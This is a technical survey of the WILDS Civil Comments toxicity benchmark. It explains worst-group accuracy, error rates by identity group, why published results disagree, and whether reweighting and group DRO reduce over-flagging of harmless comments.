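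The cells overlap, since a comment that mentions Black women counts under both "Black" and "female". They also leave out every comment that mentions none of the eight identities. The sixteen cells total 71,854 comments, with each comment counted once for every cell it falls in, so at least 46% of the test comments belong to no cell. Those comments affect only the average accuracy, which covers the whole test set. Unlike the FPR gap or BPSN AUC, worst-group accuracy does not directly compare a subgroup with its background.

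This measure replaced the Kaggle competition's score, which Koh and colleagues found too complex. They state that the competition score included pinned AUC, but this appears to be a mistake. Jigsaw's summary of the competition lists only the overall AUC and the three bias AUCs. MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of how well AI agents do machine-learning work, calculates the score from the same measures in its grading code (*mlebench/competitions/jigsaw-unintended-bias-in-toxicity-classification/grade.py*). Jigsaw's researchers had proposed pinned AUC the year before the competition, which may explain the confusion.

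### A default classifier, shared code and five runs

The default classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of the language model BERT. WILDS specifies its training settings, including a maximum of five passes through the data and a limit of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comment, which 99.95% of the comments fall within. One training run takes about four and a half hours on an NVIDIA V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

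If one team tests a new training method on a large language model and another tests a different method on DistilBERT, the results can't show which method is better. Koh and colleagues therefore reserved their main leaderboard for entries that used the default model and no outside data. A separate leaderboard tracked other approaches, such as new architectures and extra training data.

Koh and colleagues used the validation set to tune the settings and decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that this gives even standard training a slight benefit from the identity labels, because the labels influence which version of the classifier they keep.

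The WILDS Python package downloads the data, supplies the official split and calculates the results. Its *get started* guide describes two ways of feeding comments to a classifier during training. The standard loader shuffles all the training comments. The group loader picks a few groups at random and takes the same number of comments from each, so comments from rare groups appear more often than they do with the standard loader.

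Training also involves random choices, such as the order in which the classifier sees the comments. A number called the random seed sets these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce slightly different classifiers. WILDS averages the results over three seeds for most of its datasets, but uses five for Civil Comments because some small cells make the results more variable.

### The baselines in 2021

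Koh and colleagues tested seven training methods on the default model. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the five seeds, in percentage points.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.2% (0.1) | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Reweighting by label | 89.8% (0.4) | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO by label | 90.2% (0.3) | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Reweighting by label and Black identity | 89.2% (0.6) | 66.2% (1.2) |
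| CORAL | 88.7% (0.5) | 65.6% (1.3) |
| IRM | 88.8% (0.7) | 66.3% (2.1) |
| Group DRO by label and Black identity | 89.9% (0.5) | 70.0% (2.0) |

Reweighting by label trains the classifier on toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, although toxic ones are much rarer in the data. Group DRO by label also gives extra weight to whichever class currently has the higher loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The last four methods divide the training data into four sets by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people.

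Reweighting by label raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points without using any identity labels in training. The best group DRO variant, which did use them, scored only 0.8 points higher. This difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, and Koh and colleagues don't consider it significant. The variant did slightly better on comments about Black people but worse on some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. Dividing the data into 512 sets, one for each combination of the eight identities and the toxicity label, gave similar results.

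CORAL and IRM add penalties meant to make a classifier treat the four sets alike. CORAL penalises differences in how the network represents each set internally, and IRM penalises representations that would need a different decision rule for each set. The lowest penalty strength the team tried worked best for both methods, so they did little more than reweight the data. Their results are close to those of plain reweighting on the same four sets.

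These results date from 2021, and researchers have since tested many other training methods on the benchmark.

### Error rates for each identity

Koh and colleagues published a full set of accuracies by identity only for group DRO by label. The error rates below are 100% minus those accuracies.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic test comments | FPR | Toxic test comments | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
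| Black | 3,335 | 27.8% | 1,537 | 20.4% |
| White | 5,723 | 26.6% | 2,246 | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 24.0% | 1,216 | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 19.3% | 1,627 | 27.9% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 12.6% | 520 | 28.0% |
| Male | 12,092 | 11.6% | 2,203 | 24.9% |
| Female | 14,179 | 10.0% | 2,270 | 26.3% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 7.4% | 1,260 | 30.8% |

The classifier was almost four times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it mentioned Black people as if it mentioned Christians. It flagged about 930 harmless comments that mentioned Black people and 900 that mentioned Christians, although there were more than three times as many harmless comments mentioning Christians. The order of the three groups with the highest false positive rates is less certain, because the rate for comments mentioning LGBTQ people had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points across random seeds.

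Comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people have the two highest FPRs and the two lowest FNRs, while comments that mention Christians have the lowest FPR and the highest FNR. A classifier would produce this pattern if it gave higher scores to all comments about race, toxic or not, and lower scores to all comments about Christians.

Comments about LGBTQ people fit this pattern less well. The classifier missed the same share of toxic comments about LGBTQ people as about women (26.3%), but it flagged more than twice the share of harmless ones. At this threshold, at least, it was therefore worse at telling toxic from harmless comments about LGBTQ people than about women. Some differences between identities may arise because comments about some groups are harder to judge.

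### When missed abuse determines the headline figure

The 56.0% for standard training largely reflects missed toxic comments rather than severe over-flagging. The low accuracy that Koh and colleagues report for standard training is on toxic comments about other religions, where the classifier scored 57.4% and so missed 42.6% of the comments. They introduce the measure, however, as a way to detect a bias towards flagging harmless comments that mention certain groups.

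In each of the five seeds, every cell is at least as accurate as the worst one, so no cell's average accuracy can be below 56.0%. The cell for toxic comments about other religions therefore had either the lowest average accuracy or one within 1.4 points of the lowest.

The average accuracy of 92.2% comes from a test set of mostly non-toxic comments, which models with standard training classified more accurately than toxic ones. Much of the 36-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy therefore reflects the difference in accuracy between toxic and non-toxic comments. A classifier that missed 40% of toxic comments regardless of the group they mentioned would also have a large gap.

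The same problem affects group DRO by label, which has a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Toxic comments about Christians have the lowest average accuracy, at 69.2%, followed by toxic comments about other religions (72.0%) and about Muslims (72.1%). Among harmless comments, accuracy is lowest for those that mention Black people, at 72.2%. If the classifier had never flagged a harmless comment about Black, white or LGBTQ people, its worst-group accuracy would have risen by at most 0.2 points, because it would still have missed as many toxic comments about Christians.

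Koh and colleagues argue that a worst-group accuracy close to the average implies that a classifier is not wrongly associating identities with toxicity. A low worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it is, because the errors may come from over-flagging, missed abuse or both. Readers need the accuracies for all sixteen cells to tell which.

### Why the headline can be lower than every cell's average

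The headline for standard training is 56.0%, although the cell for toxic comments about other religions averaged 57.4%. The difference arises because WILDS finds the worst cell separately for each seed and then averages the five results. The worst cell can change from one seed to the next, as in this invented example with two cells and two seeds:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
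| Seed 1 | 54% | 60% | 54% |
| Seed 2 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| Average | 58% | 58% | 55% |

Both cells average 58%, but the headline figure is 55% because it averages the lowest cell score from each run. That figure can never be higher than the lowest cell average, and the two are equal only if the same cell is worst, or ties for worst, in every run. For group DRO by label, they differ by only 0.1 points, so toxic comments about Christians must have been at or near the bottom in all five runs.

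Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, so its expected value falls as chance variation in the accuracies increases, even if the classifier is no worse. This effect is stronger when cells are small. The validation set is about a third the size of the test set, and worst-group accuracy was lower on it for six of the seven training methods. With standard training, it was 50.5% on the validation set and 56.0% on the test set.

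Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of test comments, because all five classifiers are tested on the same ones. There are only 520 toxic comments about other religions, so the accuracy of 57.4% has a margin of error of about four points from the choice of comments alone.

### Error costs and overlapping identities

Worst-group accuracy gives the same weight to a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real site might weigh the two differently or change the threshold, particularly because non-toxic comments greatly outnumber toxic ones.

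With group DRO by label, the classifier's FPR was lowest for comments about Christians, at 7.4%. But harmless comments about Christians were almost ten times as common as toxic ones, so the classifier flagged about 900 harmless comments and 870 toxic ones. If a site automatically deleted the flagged comments, about half of those deletions would be mistakes.

The benchmark also has no cells for combinations of identities. A classifier might handle most comments about women and most comments about Black people well but over-flag comments about Black women. Koh and colleagues say such combinations are too rare in the dataset for reliable estimates. They suggest generating extra test comments from templates, although Perspective's results on templates had not predicted its results on real comments well.

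### The benchmark's current state

The benchmark went through several early versions. Sagawa (2020) announced version 1.0, with seven datasets, in *WILDS v1.0 Release* in December 2020. When the WILDS team released version 1.1, it warned that changes to some datasets and default models would affect experiments already under way. Results from version 1.0 may therefore not be comparable with later ones.

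Version 2.0, released in December 2021, added unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets, including Civil Comments (Koh, 2021, *WILDS v2.0 Release*). According to the WILDS website, the labeled data and the measures stayed the same, so the 2021 baselines still apply.

The package, now at version 2.0.1, still works, but according to its page the WILDS leaderboard is "no longer actively maintained". The team has moved the data to Hugging Face without changing the comments, splits or evaluation rules. Older copies of the package may still try to download the data from the previous address, so users have to update the code or download the files by hand.

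Because WILDS has no active leaderboard, recent results are scattered across individual papers. To compare them, readers have to check whether each team used the official split, the default classifier and five seeds.

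## Why do published results on the same comments differ?

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.2% for standard training on the WILDS version of Civil Comments. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.2% for standard training on the same test comments and the same sixteen cells. The first figure comes from the language model BERT and the second from a much simpler program, so the two don't conflict. Papers on this dataset also differ in how they define groups, split the comments and decide when to stop training, and each of these choices can change the result by several points.

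### The classifier and its features

Chen and colleagues represented each comment by the short sequences of text it contains and trained a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per feature. They wanted to compare training methods with everything else held fixed, not to match the best published results.

About 11% of the WILDS training comments are toxic, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), so a program that flagged nothing would be correct on about 89% of comments. Chen and colleagues' classifier was correct on 89.1%. It evidently flagged very little, so the 2.2% almost certainly comes from a cell of toxic comments.

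The best of their six training methods reached 51.6%, below the 56.0% that Koh and colleagues got from DistilBERT with standard training. Group DRO scored 45.6% on the linear classifier and 70.0% on BERT in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*. A method's result in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with a method tested on another model.

Word counts can also produce the opposite failure, where the classifier flags too many non-toxic comments. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) trained a linear classifier on weighted counts of single words and word pairs, and gave the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight. It flagged 56% of the non-toxic comments about Black people, where its accuracy was lowest (44.0%), and 40% of those about Muslims.

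The class weights probably explain why one classifier missed abuse and the other over-flagged. When toxic comments are rare, a classifier trained in the standard way tends to leave comments unflagged. Equal weights remove that tendency, and a word like "black" may then be enough to push a harmless comment over the threshold. DistilBERT had a worst-group accuracy of 69.2% when Koh and colleagues balanced the classes, so the features probably account for much of the 25-point difference from Mansouri's result.

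*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that non-toxic comments greatly outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so the main imbalance among the sixteen cells is between the two labels. Balancing the classes at any stage of training, even only for the last layer of the network, can therefore lead to a very different result.

### Sixteen cells, 72 or four

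*Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced the widely used training method JTT, follows the official definition of sixteen overlapping cells. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses the same sixteen cells for its main results and also adds a cell for each combination of identity pair and label, such as toxic comments that mention both women and Black people. Eight identities form 28 pairs, so the two labels give 56 new cells and 72 in all. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of the eight methods that paper tested.

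| Training method | 16 cells | 72 cells | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.2% | 52.8% | 4.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.9% | 51.7% | 7.2 |
| Reweighting by label | 67.7% | 61.9% | 5.8 |
| JTT | 69.4% | 60.5% | 8.9 |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 |

All eight methods did worse with 72 cells. None could have done better, because the 72 include the original 16, and adding cells can never raise the minimum. The ranking also changed. JTT went from 1.7 points ahead of reweighting by label to 1.4 points behind it, although neither difference is much larger than the variation between training runs.

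Other papers merge the eight identities into one attribute, "any identity", which leaves four groups: toxic and non-toxic comments that mention an identity, and toxic and non-toxic comments that don't. In the training data, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* used these four groups to train group DRO. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used them for testing as well as training.

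Merging the identities hides differences between them. The DistilBERT classifier that Koh and colleagues trained with group DRO by label was far more likely to flag harmless comments about Black people than about Christians. Pooling its results for the eight identities, with a comment counted once for each identity it mentions, gives a false positive rate of about 14% and a false negative rate of about 25%. The lowest group accuracy among comments that mention an identity would then be about 75% instead of 69%. The four-group version also tests toxic comments that mention no identity, which the sixteen cells leave out, and the classifier's accuracy could be lowest on those comments.

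*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) reports that its method increased JTT's worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments by 14.8%, measured on four groups. That gain can't be added to JTT's sixteen-cell result, because the method might help some identities and not others. Adding 14.8 points would give 84.2%, far above any result in the table.

Even the phrase "four groups" is ambiguous, because a paper may use four groups for training and finer ones for testing. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on four groups defined by toxicity and mentions of Black people alone, then tests on all sixteen cells. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) trains on four groups defined by toxicity and mentions of any identity, then tests on the eight identities separately.

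Papers also define "any identity" differently. Izmailov and colleagues count a mention of any of the eight WILDS identities, while Mansouri counts any of the 24 original labels. A comment that mentions only Asian people therefore counts as mentioning an identity only under Mansouri's rule.

### Splits and identity labels

Surana drew 200,000 comments from the full dataset and split them at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, whereas WILDS splits the data by article. The random split probably makes the test easier. Running the same classifier on a split by article would show how much easier.

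Surana's sample also has a different background, the set of comments labeled as mentioning no identity. About 40% of the WILDS training comments mention at least one of the eight identities, but only 1,783 of Surana's 20,000 test comments (9%) are labeled as mentioning one. This is probably because Surana drew from all 1.8 million comments, most of which identity raters never checked, and treated the empty fields as "no mention". If 22% of the comments have identity annotations and 40% of those mention an identity, about 9% of all comments would be labeled as mentioning one.

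Surana says each comment belongs to the first identity it mentions, but the eight groups add up to 2,427 comments, more than the 1,783 available. The test groups must therefore overlap, and the first-identity rule may have applied only during training. Shanmugam and Pierson drop comments that mention several groups in one category, which would produce different groups again.

The threshold for identity labels affects which comments are included in a group. Surana and Mansouri both use the usual 0.5. A lower threshold would move comments with indirect or doubtful mentions from the background into the subgroup, and those may be easier or harder to classify than comments that name the group outright. Researchers should also report whether a value of exactly 0.5 counts, because ties such as two raters out of four are common when few people rate each comment.

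### Choosing the stopping point with group labels

Training produces a slightly different classifier after every pass through the data, and researchers use the validation set to choose one. They can choose the version with the highest average accuracy or, if they have identity labels, the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* measured the effect of this choice on two image datasets. In Waterbirds, a program identifies birds against land or water backgrounds, and in CelebA, it identifies celebrities' hair colour. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.7% on Waterbirds and 42.1% on CelebA without group labels for tuning, and 84.4% and 80.3% with a tenth of the labels. JTT is attractive because it needs no group labels for training, but most of its advantage on these two datasets depended on having some for validation. The experiment did not include Civil Comments,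 so the effect there could be much smaller.

Methods compared in the same paper can also receive different amounts of tuning. Izmailov and colleagues chose the group DRO settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but did not tune standard training or reweighting for that measure. Some of group DRO's lead in such a comparison may come from the extra tuning. They also found that reweighting got worse on several datasets with longer training, so the stopping point alone could change its rank.

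Some methods use the validation labels even more directly. Deep feature reweighting, which Izmailov and colleagues used to study what networks learn, retrains the last layer on validation examples chosen so that all groups are equally common. Its results are not comparable with those of standard training that never used an identity label, even though the method can accurately be called "standard training plus a new last layer".

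### How much of a difference is chance?

A cell's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of comments. If the comments are independent, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of comments. For standard training's 57.4% on the 520 toxic comments about other religions in WILDS, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.574 × 0.426 / 520), or 4.3 percentage points. The accuracy on a much larger set of similar comments could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 62%. Halving the margin would take about 2,080 comments.

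Papers differ in the smallest group they report. WILDS chose identities with at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments, Mansouri required 100 comments per cell, and Surana required 50 per identity. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 500 comments, 9 for 100 and 13 for 50. Surana published uncertainty intervals for the main results and left out BNSP AUC, the measure of missed abuse, for four of the eight identities because those identities had too few toxic comments.

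Two classifiers can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same comments, because the difference in their accuracies depends only on the comments that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose there are 50 such comments among the 520. If the classifiers are equally good, the difference between their accuracies will usually be within 2.7 points of zero, so a one-point lead in that cell would be weak evidence that one classifier is better.

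The number printed after a result often covers only the variation between training runs, and papers calculate it in two ways. *WILDS* gives standard deviations, which describe how much single runs differ. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average and are smaller by a factor of √5 when there are five runs. Its standard error of 0.9 for standard training corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with 3.6 in *WILDS*. The two averages, 57.2% and 56.0%, are close enough that the difference could be chance.

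### Why the lowest of many cells is too low

Chance also lowers measured worst-group accuracy, because the lowest result tends to come from a cell that scored below its true accuracy. This effect is stronger with more cells and with smaller ones. With eight independent cells of 500 comments, all with a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest result would average about 67%. With 28 cells of 100 comments, it would average about 61%.

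The six-point difference between those averages is similar to the drops that *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* found when it added pairs of identities, so chance could account for a large part of those drops. The calculation doesn't show how large a part, because real cells overlap and vary in size and difficulty. Still, the drops alone are weak evidence that classifiers handle combinations of identities worse than single ones.

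One remedy is to use half of the test comments to find the worst cell and the other half to measure its accuracy. The choice of cell doesn't bias this measurement downward, but the margin of error is wider because fewer comments are used.

### A fixed dataset and a changing classifier

The comments and labels in Civil Comments stay the same, so a researcher can repeat a test years later if the classifier is still available. Tests of Perspective, the scoring service that many studies used, could not be repeated this way. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, and 140 used it as a measuring instrument, for example to filter training data or to grade the output of language models. The other 18 were critiques.

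Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a full record of changes or letting users request a fixed version. The review describes a 2023 test of the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to check whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version, and about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic while 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a large set of tests.

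The gap between identities measured with Perspective may therefore differ from one year to another because Jigsaw changed the classifier. The rescoring doesn't show whether those gaps grew or shrank, since a general fall in scores could affect every group alike. Old results are also hard to repeat because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, and many papers did not state the threshold they used.

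Nobody will be able to rerun these tests once Jigsaw shuts down the service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers, scores and details of the queries, but researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets. The scores are a single snapshot of the classifier's behaviour. Researchers can apply new thresholds or group definitions to them, but they can't score a new sentence or replace "gay" with "straight" in an existing one to see how its score changes.

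Switching to another online service would not solve the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. They recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers.

### What a paper must state

For someone else to repeat a result on Civil Comments, the paper needs to give:

- the version of the dataset, the exact split, whether it separates articles, and what happened to comments without identity annotations
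- the list of identities, the cut for counting a mention, the treatment of comments that mention several groups, and the number of comments in each cell
- the model and its features, the weight given to each class in training, and the threshold
- which labels guided the tuning and the stopping point, separately for each method
- the number of training runs, whether the reported spread is a standard deviation or a standard error, and the margin of error from the test comments
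- for an online service, the date of the queries, the version if there is one, and any limit on the length of the text

If papers published the classifier's score for every test comment, along with the comment's identifier, readers could check much of this themselves. They could regroup the comments, change the threshold or calculate a margin of error without training anything, even after the classifier was no longer available.

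## Does raising worst-group accuracy reduce over-flagging?

On the WILDS version of Civil Comments, models trained the standard way are usually least accurate on toxic comments. A new training method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy just by flagging more comments, which catches more abuse but also increases over-flagging. Much of the reported progress seems to come from flagging more comments.

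### How reweighting and group DRO change training

In standard training, every comment counts equally towards the average loss. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare groups. Surana used this formula, with a maximum weight of 50:

Weight = N / (G × n)

N is the number of training comments, G is the number of groups, and n is the number of comments in the comment's own group. Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments, 100 of which mention gay people, and the toxic shares are similar to those in Civil Comments:

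| Group | Comments | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no mention | 828 | 0.30 | 250 |
| Toxic, no mention | 72 | 3.47 | 250 |
| Non-toxic, mention | 72 | 3.47 | 250 |
| Toxic, mention | 28 | 8.93 | 250 |

Before reweighting, 28% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so the mention helps to predict toxicity. After reweighting, toxic comments have half the weight in each group, so the mention alone no longer helps to predict toxicity.

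The reweighting also raises the ratio of toxic to non-toxic weight, by a factor of 11.5 for comments that don't mention an identity (the background) but only 2.6 for comments that do. Scores should therefore rise overall, and most for background comments. Harmless comments about gay people become less likely to outscore toxic background comments, which improves BPSN AUC. But toxic comments about gay people become more likely to score below harmless background comments, which lowers BNSP AUC.

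In the same example, reweighting by label alone would instead raise the toxic share of the weight to 78% for comments that mention gay people and 44% for the rest. The mention would still predict toxicity, and a classifier relying on it alone would now flag every comment that mentions gay people.

Group DRO changes each group's weight during training. For each small batch of comments, the program calculates each group's average loss L and multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηL), where η is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the classifier using the weighted loss. With Surana's η of 0.001, two groups with equal starting weights and steady losses of 1.0 and 0.2 would have weights of 0.69 and 0.31 after 1,000 batches. Chen and colleagues write the goal as minimising the highest loss that any mixture of the groups can produce, which is the loss of the worst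 group.

### Methods that need few or no group labels

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, finds the training comments it got wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. The second round needs enough mistakes to learn from. *UNMASK* left JTT out of its Civil Comments tests because BERT got only about 3% of the comments wrong.

Other methods retrain only the network's last layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) explains that this works if the network has already learned both useful and misleading features through standard training, but its last layer relies too heavily on the misleading ones. MARLA, introduced in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), also corrects the last layer. It concentrates on examples where the original classifier assigned the true label a low probability.

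### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives recent results on the sixteen WILDS cells. The results for standard training, group DRO and POTER come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. POTER gives more weight to training examples that resemble a chosen mixture of groups from the validation set.

| Training method | Use of group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
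|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| POTER | Validation | 89.9% | 71.0% |
| MARLA | None | 91.4% | 71.6% |
| Last-layer retraining with *UNMASK*'s cues | None | 91.0% | 71.8% |
| MARLA | Tuning only | 90.9% | 72.9% |

Plain reweighting by label reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.2% in the 2021 WILDS baselines and 67.7% in a later test on BERT. The best recent result is about four to five points higher. That gap is close to the margin of error for the smallest toxic cell, and the figures come from different papers and models. None of these recent papers compares its method with plain reweighting by label under the same conditions.

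The highest worst-group accuracies have also risen little since 2021. That year, *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely et al., 2021) reported 72.8% for a method that favours changes to the classifier that help several groups at once.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher worst-group accuracy of 74.0%. Its method, SCER, penalises a classifier for relying on differences between groups with the same label. However, standard training already scores 63.7% in the paper's comparison, with an average accuracy of only 85.4%, so the comparison probably did not follow the official protocol. Sampling rare classes more often scored 73.3%, and the 0.7-point gap is smaller than SCER's variation between runs. When *UNMASK* tested SCER on the sixteen WILDS cells, using automatically discovered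 cues as groups, SCER reached 67.1% on BERT.

The choice of identities for tuning can matter more than the choice of method. MARLA scored between 65.2% and 66.8% when its developers tuned it with labels for only one identity (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim) and tested it on all of them. Surprisingly, it scored higher, 71.6%, with no group labels. The two experiments probably differ in other ways, since *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports 63.2% for standard training in one and 48.0% in the other.

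### Catching more abuse by flagging more comments

Every method in the table has lower average accuracy than standard training, probably because it produces more false positives. In the 2021 baselines, reweighting by label raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. The higher worst-group accuracy suggests that the classifier caught more toxic comments. If it did, average accuracy could fall only because the classifier also flagged more harmless ones. About 11% of the comments are toxic, so the 2.4-point fall would mean that the overall false positive rate (FPR) rose by at least 2.7 percentage points.

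In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues' linear classifier, over-flagging rose along with worst-group accuracy. With standard training, the classifier flagged almost nothing, so it flagged very few harmless comments. Group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy by 43 points, but its average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 77.0%. It was now wrong about 23% of comments, more than twice the share that are toxic, so even if it missed every toxic comment, it must have flagged at least 13% of the harmless ones.

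Raising worst-group accuracy can reduce over-flagging when the group with the lowest accuracy consists of harmless comments. Mansouri's classifier was least accurate on harmless comments about Black people, so its worst-group accuracy could rise only if it flagged fewer of them.

### Less over-flagging and a lower rank

*UNMASK* reports a case in which the classifier that over-flags more scores better on the headline measure. The study had found ten misleading cues, most of which involve the names of identity groups, and it trained BERT to rely on them less using a method called product of experts. This method combines the main classifier with a small model that is given only the cues, so the main classifier gains little from learning what the cues already predict.

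For comparison, the study applied the same method with three simpler ways of choosing cues. One, PMI, picks the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to a label. All ten were insults, and none named an identity group.

| | *UNMASK*'s cues | PMI's cues |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 65.96% | 69.34% |
| Accuracy on toxic comments about Christians | 67.30% | 69.34% |
| Average over the sixteen cells | 77.64% | 78.07% |

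The classifier trained with *UNMASK*'s cues was more accurate than the average of the three simpler versions on non-toxic comments about all eight identity groups. The advantage ranged from 0.12 to 6.10 points and was largest for comments about Black and LGBTQ people, which toxicity classifiers often over-flag. On toxic comments, it was less accurate for all eight groups, by 0.90 to 5.86 points. It therefore over-flagged less but missed more toxic comments, and it still ranked below PMI on a benchmark meant to detect over-flagging.

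The reason is that PMI's worst group was toxic comments about Christians. Its worst-group accuracy equals its average accuracy on those comments, so that group must have been the lowest in every run. PMI could have flagged many more harmless comments about Black people without changing its worst-group accuracy, as long as its accuracy on them stayed above its accuracy on toxic comments about Christians.

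Raising the threshold for flagging comments that mention an identity would also increase accuracy in every non-toxic cell and reduce it in every toxic one, so the result doesn't show that *UNMASK*'s cues made the classifier better at telling toxic from harmless comments. Average accuracy over the sixteen cells was 77.67% with standard training and between 77.64% and 78.19% with the four sets of cues, even though two of those sets raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points or more. Gains on one class of comments were nearly cancelled by losses on the other.

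The ranking also depends on how the classifier uses the cues. With last-layer retraining instead of product of experts, *UNMASK*'s cues gave the best worst-group accuracy, 71.8%, compared with 64.8% for PMI's. The study doesn't compare the results cell by cell for that experiment.

### Three training methods on one sample

Surana trained DistilBERT on the same 160,000 comments with standard training, reweighting and group DRO, and tested each version on 20,000 others. The groups combined the first identity mentioned with the toxicity label. These are the results for comments that mention white people:

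| | Standard | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Average score of harmless comments | 0.214 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Error gap at a threshold of 0.5 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |

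Both alternatives raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities. For comments about gay or lesbian people, reweighting raised it from 0.801 to 0.917. But for each of the four identities with enough toxic comments to measure BNSP AUC (white, Christian, female and male), both alternatives lowered it by more than they raised BPSN AUC. Subgroup AUC did not change, so the classifier had only shifted each group's scores relative to the background, without getting better at separating toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

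The study does not include BNSP AUC for comments about Black, Muslim, Jewish, gay or lesbian people, so it does not show how much more abuse of these groups the reweighted classifier would miss.

The group DRO results are weak evidence about the method itself because training never gave much weight to the identity groups. Surana reports that 83% of the group weight remained on background comments. One possible reason is that a batch of 16 comments contains only one or two that mention any identity, so the program rarely updates most groups' weights.

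### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's scores are from observed frequencies. Researchers sort the comments into bins by score, 15 in this study, and calculate:

ECE = Σ (comments in bin / all comments) × |average score in bin − share toxic in bin|

Suppose 60 comments have an average score of 0.10 and 12% of them are toxic, while another 40 have an average score of 0.80 and 60% are toxic. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.092. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

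The calibration gap in the table is the subgroup's ECE minus the background's. Reweighting tripled the gap for comments about white people and raised it from 0.085 to 0.230 for comments about Black people. A site could therefore be even less confident that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every group. Group DRO almost eliminated the gap, but mainly by making calibration much worse in the background, where the ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.118. It also worsened calibration for comments about every identity except Jewish people.

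Surana counts a gap as significant when its uncertainty interval excludes zero. This test is too lenient for small groups, because chance differences within the bins add to the ECE instead of cancelling out. If scores were spread evenly over the 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 276 comments and 0.13 on 83. Real scores bunch near zero, which lowers these figures, but chance could still explain much of the gap under standard training. Chance can't explain gaps as large as 0.23 in groups of 146 and 276 comments.

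### Harmless comments with very high scores

Average scores and AUCs can improve even as a few harmless comments get much higher toxicity scores. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people but raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. Based on the published percentages, this appears to be a rise from one comment to 19, out of about 183. A site that automatically removed everything above 0.9 would have wrongly removed far more of these comments after reweighting, even though the BPSN AUC improved.

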